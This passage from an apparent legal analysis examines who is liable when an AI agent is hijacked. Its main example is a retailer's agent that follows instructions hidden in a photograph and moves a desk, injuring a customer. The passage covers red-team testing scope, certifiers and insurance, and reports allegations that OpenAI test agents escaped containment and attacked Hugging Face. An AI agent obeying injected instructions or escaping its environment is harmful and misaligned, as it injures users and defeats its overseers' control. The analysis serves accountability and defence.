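This rule applies only if the agent was defective, and a successful attack alone doesn't prove that it was. If any child could have written the note, the agent clearly lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. If the attack had taken a team of experts six months, the retailer could argue that nobody expects a furniture shop to withstand it. A certificate that stated the level of attacker the agent was tested against would therefore be much more useful to the court than one that only recorded a pass.

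The retailer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter what the retailer or its laboratory knew. Hidden instructions in images had been public knowledge since at least 2023, so the defence would fail here.

Whether a flaw was discoverable could be disputed in a case like Infineon's, where about 80 evaluations missed a flaw that Roche then found. A court could reasonably conclude that the knowledge needed to find the flaw had existed for years but nobody had applied it in the right place. On this view, the clean evaluations do not show that the flaw was undiscoverable.

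A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has control in this sense.

The defence based on scientific knowledge remains available for software, but it refers to knowledge at launch "or during the period" of the manufacturer's control. The better reading is that the defence ends when the knowledge appears, since the second half of the phrase would otherwise have no effect, though a manufacturer might argue that ignorance at launch is enough. On that reading, if someone published a new attack in March 2027, the retailer could not defend a claim for an injury in June by showing that the attack was unknown in January.

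In some countries, even an undiscoverable flaw may lead to liability. Member states can keep existing laws that exclude the defence that a flaw was undiscoverable, and can introduce new exclusions for specific types of product if these are proportionate and in the public interest. They can't create a general exemption for certified products, because the Directive doesn't allow national law to be less strict or to limit the customer's claim.

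### The same claim in the United States

In the United States, the customer would probably sue for negligence under her state's law. She would have to show that the retailer or the developer owed her a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and thereby caused her injury. As in Europe, a customer who lost only money would usually do better with a contract claim, because American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

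The retailer clearly owes some duty of care to a customer whose desk it can move. The developer never dealt with her, but American manufacturers have owed such a duty to the eventual users of their products since *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 case about a car with a defective wheel. The developer may still argue that it couldn't foresee anyone connecting its model to furniture.

To decide whether there was a breach, the jury asks what a reasonable company would have done. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody uses a photograph to cause a $1 million injury during the life of the agent. The expected harm is then $20,000. At the earlier rate, an 80-hour red-team test costs $16,000. If the test has a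 60% chance of finding the flaw, it prevents only $12,000 of expected harm, and the retailer could defend its decision to skip the test.

But the retailer could also have paid a programmer $3,000 to stop the agent from sending desk commands after it reads a photograph, which would have prevented almost all of the $20,000. The customer's lawyer should therefore focus more on the retailer's failure to block those commands than on the missing test. Juries rarely make this calculation, but most would understand that it was careless to leave a motor connected to an untested control.

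The vandal's crime is not necessarily a defence. Under the usual rule in the *Restatement of Torts*, a widely used summary of American case law, a crime doesn't excuse a company if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front door can be liable to a tenant whom an intruder attacks. The laboratory's typed messages included imitation cheats, which would help the customer show that the retailer had expected dishonest people to attack its agent. The retailer could reply that it had expected thieves, not vandals, but the customer normally has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

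### Why meeting a standard is not a full defence

The certificate would count as evidence of care, since the retailer paid experts to test its agent, but it wouldn't be conclusive. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply them, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

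Courts usually take the same approach to safety laws and official standards, treating them as minimum requirements. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can be enough to prove negligence, but a company that follows the rule may still be negligent if a reasonable company would have done more. This makes sense for a test with a limited scope, because the people who wrote a standard for typed messages made no decision about photographs. A jury that finds the retailer careless about photographs therefore isn't overruling them.

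Official approval gives a company more protection from liability when regulators have examined the product closely. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred state-law claims about a heart catheter because the federal regulator had reviewed its safety in depth before approving it. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims about a pacemaker component that the regulator had cleared mainly because it resembled an older device. Both outcomes depended on the wording of a federal law on medical devices, so they don't apply directly to AI. But they suggest that a certificate should protect a company only against claims about dangers that someone examined.

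### A list of untested channels as evidence

Lawyers on both sides would want to use a certificate's list of untested channels. Suppose the developer had told the retailer in writing that nobody had tested how the model handles instructions hidden in images. If the retailer then connected the model to desks, the developer could argue that it had given a clear warning and that the retailer's design caused the accident. The Directive gives a component manufacturer a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. In the United States, the warning would help the developer defend against a failure-to-warn claim.

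The warning protects the developer much less if it goes to the customer. Few people who want to report a scratched desk will read a list of tested inputs, and a warning can't make an unreasonable design safe. The retailer also can't expect customers to avoid the photograph button it has put in front of them.

The same list proves that the company knew about the gap. In Europe this adds little to a customer's case, because the customer doesn't have to prove fault and the defence based on scientific knowledge depends on the objective state of that knowledge, not on what the company knew. In the United States it defeats any claim that the danger was unforeseeable, and it may support punitive damages, which California allows when a company consciously disregards people's safety.

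What the company did after listing a condition as untested therefore matters most. A list showing that photographs were untested and that the agent never receives them is good evidence of care, while one showing that untested photographs were connected to the desk controls is close to an admission of carelessness. Keeping no list protects a company less than it might hope, because American manufacturers generally have to warn about dangers they could have known about as well as those they knew about, and a jury may take a missing list as a sign that nobody looked.

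Legislators could reduce the legal risk of being honest about untested channels. American courts normally don't let claimants use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making them. A similar rule could stop claimants from using a company's list of untested channels to prove knowledge, but only if the company had closed or restricted the channel in question.

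### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, seeking court orders and civil penalties. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which concerns harm to the community as a whole. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims.

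PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's June suit also pleads negligence and strict liability and seeks damages.

The California Attorney General argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint alleges that the company removes or omits safeguards during testing, and that in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

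Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements. The company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps the state argue that OpenAI could have foreseen one. It had also said publicly that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The complaint alleges that these assurances were misleading and that the company didn't follow its own internal policies. If the court agrees, a developer could face penalties for breaking a voluntary safety promise even in a state that doesn't require audits of such promises.

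According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and correct such behaviour, and that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. The second point may not help OpenAI much, because the danger was easier to foresee if every laboratory knew of the problem. The tugboat owners also lost although they had followed common practice. The point could still persuade a judge that no developer yet knows how to prevent such incidents completely.

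These are allegations, and the case differs from the retailer's because no outsider attacked OpenAI's models. But it shows how a court might judge a company's choice of test conditions when those conditions endanger other people.

### Raine v. OpenAI

A second case against OpenAI concerns conditions that tests left out. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, claims strict product liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn.

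The complaint argues in part that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o, the model Adam used, almost entirely with single questions. On questions about instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100% in these tests. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several messages, the score fell to 73.5%. The second test may also have been harder in other ways, so conversation length might not explain the whole drop. But if people normally use a product in long conversations, a perfect score on single questions is weak evidence that it is safe.

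An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by DW acknowledged that safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. Edelson PC treats a similar statement in an OpenAI blog post as an admission that the company knew of the flaw and kept selling the product. A developer that publishes a list of weaknesses without restricting the use that triggers them risks having that list used as evidence against it.

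In their complaint, however, the parents call the company's explanation about long conversations a "distraction". Their case rests mainly on the allegation that OpenAI deliberately removed a rule that had made ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm. If they prove that, they can win even if OpenAI's testing was adequate.

In its answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and got round its safeguards. This argument will recur in many AI cases, because almost any user who obtains forbidden output has in some sense got round a safeguard. California's product liability law covers reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. A developer that knows how distressed teenagers rephrase a refused question will find it hard to call the rephrasing unforeseeable. The misuse argument is much stronger against an expert who spends weeks on a jailbreak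 and then sues over the result.

The courts haven't settled these questions. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December 2026) described relatives who did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### Safe harbour or strict liability

Some people want legislators rather than courts to decide the matter. One proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from certain claims if it meets stated conditions. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that private bodies under government supervision should certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect developers of systems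 used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers publish documentation about those systems.

Supporters argue that expert bodies can set clearer and more up-to-date rules than juries, who see one accident at a time and know how it ended. Under such rules, a developer would know in advance what it has to do. This is a fair criticism of negligence law, under which the retailer can't be sure whether 80 hours of testing is enough until a jury decides.

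Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers of advanced AI would pay for the harm their dangerous systems cause, even if nobody could identify a precaution they had missed. Weil would add punitive damages when a system narrowly avoided causing a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. He is mainly concerned with catastrophes, but his reasoning also applies to smaller harms. The developer knows its system best, and strict liability gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court or standards committee has thought of.

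The effect on testing is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an agent has ten channels and its certificate requires tests of four. Each untested channel carries a 1% chance of a $4 million injury, an expected harm of $40,000. A test costs $16,000, and the resulting repairs halve the risk:

| Rule | What the developer saves by testing one of the other six channels | Does it test them? |
|---|---|---|
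| Strict liability, and every victim claims | $20,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, but only half the victims claim | $10,000 | No |
| Safe harbour for the whole certified system | Nothing | No |
| Safe harbour for tested channels, strict liability for the rest | $40,000, or $20,000 if half the victims claim | Yes |

A safe harbour that covers the whole system gives the developer the least reason to look for new weaknesses. Once the system is certified, another test costs money and may reveal a problem the developer would rather not know about. A certification body could require tests of more channels each year, but attackers would usually try those channels first.

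Strict liability gives the right incentive if victims claim compensation. Many can't, because they never learn what happened or can't trace the harm to a particular system. A small developer may also go bankrupt before it pays a large claim, so its incentive is weaker than the table suggests. Compulsory insurance would help with the bankruptcy problem, especially if insurers charged more to cover untested channels.

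The last rule in the table ties the protection to the scope of the certificate. This rewards a developer for every channel it adds to the test, even if some victims never claim. But it also encourages the developer to buy the cheapest test that qualifies, and it leaves people injured through tested channels without compensation from the developer. Legislators would therefore have to specify the skill and hours of the attackers used in the test, and either set up a fund for those victims or limit the protection to punitive damages. With the limit, victims could still recover their losses, but the reward for testing would be smaller.

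## Liability of auditors and certifiers

If the retailer goes bankrupt before it pays, the customer whose fingers the desk broke may sue the laboratory that certified the agent. She would be asking the laboratory to pay for harm that came through the photograph button, which it never tested. Certifiers have rarely had to pay in such cases. The main European exception concerns breast implants, and French courts took ten years to settle that the certifier was at fault.

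### Obstacles to a claim

The laboratory contracts with the retailer, not the customer. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had approved the books of a company that turned out to be insolvent, and a lender who had relied on their approval sued them. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because it would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

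American courts are more willing to allow claims against certifiers when someone is physically hurt than when someone only loses money. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. A customer whose fingers were broken would therefore have a better case against the laboratory than one whose refund was stolen.

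The claimant must also show that the laboratory did something wrong. It kept its promise to send the agent 2,000 typed messages and report the results, and it never guaranteed that the agent was safe. If the certificate says "typed messages only", she can hardly claim that it reassured her about photographs. Her case is stronger if the laboratory let the retailer advertise the agent as "independently certified secure" without stating the test's limits.

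Finally, the plaintiff has to prove that a proper test would have prevented her injury. American courts usually require her to show that this is more likely than not. If a red team needs 100 hours on average to find a flaw, a 40-hour test has only a 33% chance of finding it, so skipping that test probably made no difference. A test would need to last about 70 hours to have a better than even chance of finding the flaw. The photograph trick is easier to find than such a flaw, which helps her case.

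### The silicone in PIP's implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. A judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), sets out the history. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004 it also certified the design of an implant whose file specified a gel from the American company Nusil.

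By then PIP had been using an unapproved silicone for more than a year. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that month. The implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed. Many of the women sought compensation from TÜV.

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. According to the German findings recorded in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), it never looked at PIP's business records or had an implant checked. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland replies that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. It adds that PIP gave TÜV's auditors extensive paperwork about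 the approved gel and systematically hid the rest. French criminal courts agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud.

But PIP left evidence of its deception in its purchasing database. The company deleted the entries for unapproved gel but kept those for Nusil, which showed that purchases fell steeply from 2002 and stopped in 2004. PIP made about 20,000 of the implants in 2004, as many as in the previous three years together.

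### What the EU court decided

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. She lost in the first two courts. The appeal court held that TÜV's contract with PIP did not protect patients, and that including them would extend TÜV's liability without limit, as Cardozo had also feared. It also found that TÜV was not at fault, because regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing.

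Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive on medical devices required. In February 2017, the EU court answered that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, check devices or read business records, but must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations if there are signs that a device might not comply. The court derived this from the notified body's duty to suspend or withdraw a certificate when a manufacturer no longer meets the requirements, which would be meaningless if the body could ignore such signs.

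The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, which contradicted one of the German appeal court's reasons. But it said that whether a patient can claim compensation from a careless notified body depends on national law. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, and the court said this requirement alone did not give patients a right to compensation.

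### One rule, opposite results

Schmitt's claim failed in June 2017, and the other German claims failed too. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, with the last claim finally dismissed in autumn 2023, and reports that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims.

French courts disagreed about TÜV's liability. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay each claimant €3,000. An appeal court reversed this in 2015, and the Cour de cassation quashed the reversal in October 2018. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges should have asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown that it bought far too little gel for the implants it sold.

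In a parallel case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The court admitted 13,456 women's claims and rejected 6,205 because the women's papers did not show that they had the certified model.

TÜV appealed, arguing that nobody could have expected its auditors to make the comparison, because they would have had to pick one gel out of many raw materials and then allow for stocks and cancelled orders. It also said that PIP's rupture rate had stayed around 0.04%, the industry average, until it rose in late 2009.

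In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault. The auditors had checked the purchasing department, and some had told criminal investigators that checking the raw material supply was one of the first steps in such an audit. A year of production without any approved gel was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. The appeal court had found that such a visit would inevitably have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they heard auditors were coming. Asking Nusil about its deliveries would have confirmed it.

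The French reasoning is more convincing on this evidence. Existing stocks might explain one year of low purchases, but an auditor who saw no purchases at all should at least have asked about it. Under the German approach, only known warning signs create a duty to investigate, so an auditor who never opens the records is safer from liability than one who opens them and misses something. The French courts avoided this problem by counting what the auditors should have noticed during the work they said they had done.

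Even so, the judgment did not settle who would be paid. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards, though the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the missing purchases at an audit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question to a court in Lyon. A woman who received her implants in 2003 will struggle to base a claim on an audit a year later. The same day, the Cour de cassation quashed a ruling against more than 200 women living in Sweden, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*.

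Three months before these rulings, the court in Aix had awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, with awards ranging from €7,000 to just over €37,000, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The Cour de cassation has since kept to its position. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026) cites its decisions of January and June 2024 for the rule that a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced or fact-driven inspections that could have revealed the defect.

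### When the deceiver is an outsider

PIP deceived its own certifier, whereas the vandal who lowered the desk had no connection to the retailer. This difference affects a claim against the laboratory in two ways.

A certifier loses one of its best excuses, that the client deceived it, when the untested condition was in plain view. TÜV could say that its client, the breast implant maker PIP, had lied about the gel, but the retailer's photograph button was visible to anyone on its website. A developer can still deceive an AI auditor, for example by tuning the system to a test the developer knows in advance, and the auditor's position is then closer to TÜV's.

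Warning signs are also harder to find in the retailer's case than in PIP's. PIP's fraud left traces in its accounts because the company had to buy silicone, but an attack that nobody has yet tried leaves no trace in the retailer's records. The retailer also used the same product that the laboratory certified, so there was no discrepancy like the one that mattered in France. Under the French rulings, a certifier is liable for missing a contradiction in what it was checking, but not for everything outside its scope.

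A laboratory can still come across signs that its scope is wrong. If the retailer sends it 5,000 old complaints as models for the test messages, a third contain the words "see attached photo", and the laboratory writes 2,000 messages without photographs, a judge who followed the French approach could compare this to 20,000 implants and no gel. After certification, the signs might be a customer's report of a strange refund or a published attack on agents that read images. An auditor who sees such a sign should ask for the logs, test the suspected weakness or suspend the certificate.

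If the laboratory were a notified body under the EU AI Act, it would probably owe the same duty of vigilance that the EU court recognised in *Schmitt*. The Act also obliges notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes their liability. The EU reacted to the PIP scandal by requiring surprise audits of medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits, during which the notified body "may" carry out further tests, but it doesn't require surprise audits. A company that assesses its own hiring program has no notified body, so a rejected applicant would have no certifier to sue.

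The retailer's laboratory sold a voluntary certificate, so none of these statutory duties applies to it. The customer would have to rely on ordinary negligence law and on what the laboratory saw.

### Payment-card assessors

Security assessors in the payment-card industry have more experience with outside attackers. Card companies require shops that handle card payments to follow a security standard, and larger shops usually hire an approved assessor to check that they do. When criminals steal card numbers from an assessed shop, banks have to replace the cards and refund the fraudulent charges, and some banks have tried to recover the money from the assessor.

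In late 2013 hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target, which had passed a security assessment weeks earlier. Two banks, Trustmark and Green Bank, sued Target and the security company Trustwave in March 2014. They alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's network in September 2013 and reported no vulnerabilities. Trustwave replied that Target had not outsourced its data security to Trustwave and that it did not monitor Target's network. Both banks dropped their claims within days, so the court did not decide whether an assessor is liable to banks for the cost of a breach.

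Affinity Gaming, a casino operator, was Trustwave's own client, so it did not face the same contractual obstacle. It hired Trustwave in 2013 to investigate a breach, not to certify its systems. According to its lawsuit, Trustwave examined only a small part of the network and declared the breach contained, and a second firm later found that the intruders still had a way in. Affinity sued in Nevada in late 2015 for fraud, negligence and breach of contract, among other claims. Trustwave denied wrongdoing, and no court appears to have ruled on whether its investigation was careless.

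In 2018 two insurers, Lexington and Beazley, sued Trustwave to recover $30 million they had paid after a 2008 breach at Heartland, a payment processor whose compliance Trustwave had certified. This case doesn't seem to have produced a finding of liability either.

Suits against assessors rarely reach judgment, for several reasons. The assessor's contract often limits damages, sometimes to little more than its fee. Most victims lose only money, and American negligence law gives little protection against purely financial loss. Both sides also have reasons to settle, since a trial would publicise the client's weak security and the assessor's methods.

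The assessor can also argue that the client complied on the day of the assessment and stopped complying later. Card companies have encouraged this argument. In 2009 a Visa executive said that no company had been found to comply with the standard at the time of its breach. If investigators treat every breach as proof that the company had stopped complying, no breach can ever show that the assessment was wrong. A laboratory that certifies an AI system should therefore keep a copy of the version it tested. A court could then rerun the attack on that copy to see whether the system was already vulnerable when the laboratory approved it.

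### What the AI audit laws say about auditors

The new state laws cover who may audit in more detail than who pays when an audit is wrong. Transparency Coalition's outline of the Illinois and California laws mentions no compulsory insurance, no immunity and no right for injured people to sue the auditor.

Early drafts of SB 813, the Californian law on standards for auditors, would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against some injury claims. Such a rule makes the certifier's liability more important, because if the developer is protected and the certifier owes no duty to third parties, the victim may have nobody to sue.

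Unless a statute provides otherwise, ordinary state law governs the auditor's liability. A developer could probably sue an Illinois auditor it hired who reported substantial compliance without checking. Someone injured through a jailbreak would have a much weaker claim, because the auditor examined whether the developer followed its framework and may never have tested the model.

California's register of auditors could at least help victims indirectly. The state could remove an auditor who ignores warning signs, if the law's rules allow it. It could also make insurance a condition of registration, as EU law does for notified bodies.

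Legislators would still have to decide how much liability to impose. If a laboratory had to pay for every injury, it would become an insurer. In the earlier example of an agent with ten channels, the laboratory would earn $64,000 for testing four of them and be liable for $240,000 of expected harm from the six that nobody had asked it to examine. It would either refuse the work or charge several times as much.

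A narrower rule would be more workable. The laboratory would pay if it tested carelessly, misstated the scope of its tests or ignored signs that a reasonable auditor would have followed up. A contractual limit on damages could bind the client but not people with physical injuries. The rule would give the laboratory a reason to ask about the photographs without making it pay for an attack that nobody could have anticipated.

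### Insurance

Insurance could pay victims regardless of who was at fault, but ordinary policies are becoming less dependable for harm involving AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, among other losses. A retailer whose general liability policy includes that exclusion might have to pay for the broken fingers itself.

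The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including the professional liability insurance that pays for an adviser's mistakes. A laboratory that tests AI systems should check whether such a clause would leave its main business uninsured.

Specialist cover is also available. Since 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, has offered a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays for certain losses if an AI system performs worse than an initial assessment led the buyer to expect. The policy suits a chatbot that becomes less accurate, but whether it covers a deliberate attack depends on its wording. AIUC, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to its own standard, which includes regular technical tests.

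These products link insurance to testing, but no insurer appears to publish how much a red-team test lowers the premium. In the ten-channel example, a $16,000 test would save the insurer $20,000 in expected payments, so the insurer could in principle pay for the test itself. To do this reliably, it would need to know how often agents that passed a given test were later attacked successfully, and few companies share such records.

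Attacks that spread from one system to another are a more serious problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops' agents, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $1 million, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If all the agents share a model and a weakness, there may instead be a 1% chance that all 1,000 shops claim at once. The average annual cost is still $1 million, but a bad year costs $100 million. The insurer can cap its total payout for a single attack method, but then each shop would recover only part of its loss in such a year.

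An insurer can also set conditions before anyone is hurt and, unlike the laboratory, would lose its own money if it failed to do so. For example, it could refuse to cover the desk controls until the retailer had tested the photograph button or disconnected it from those controls.
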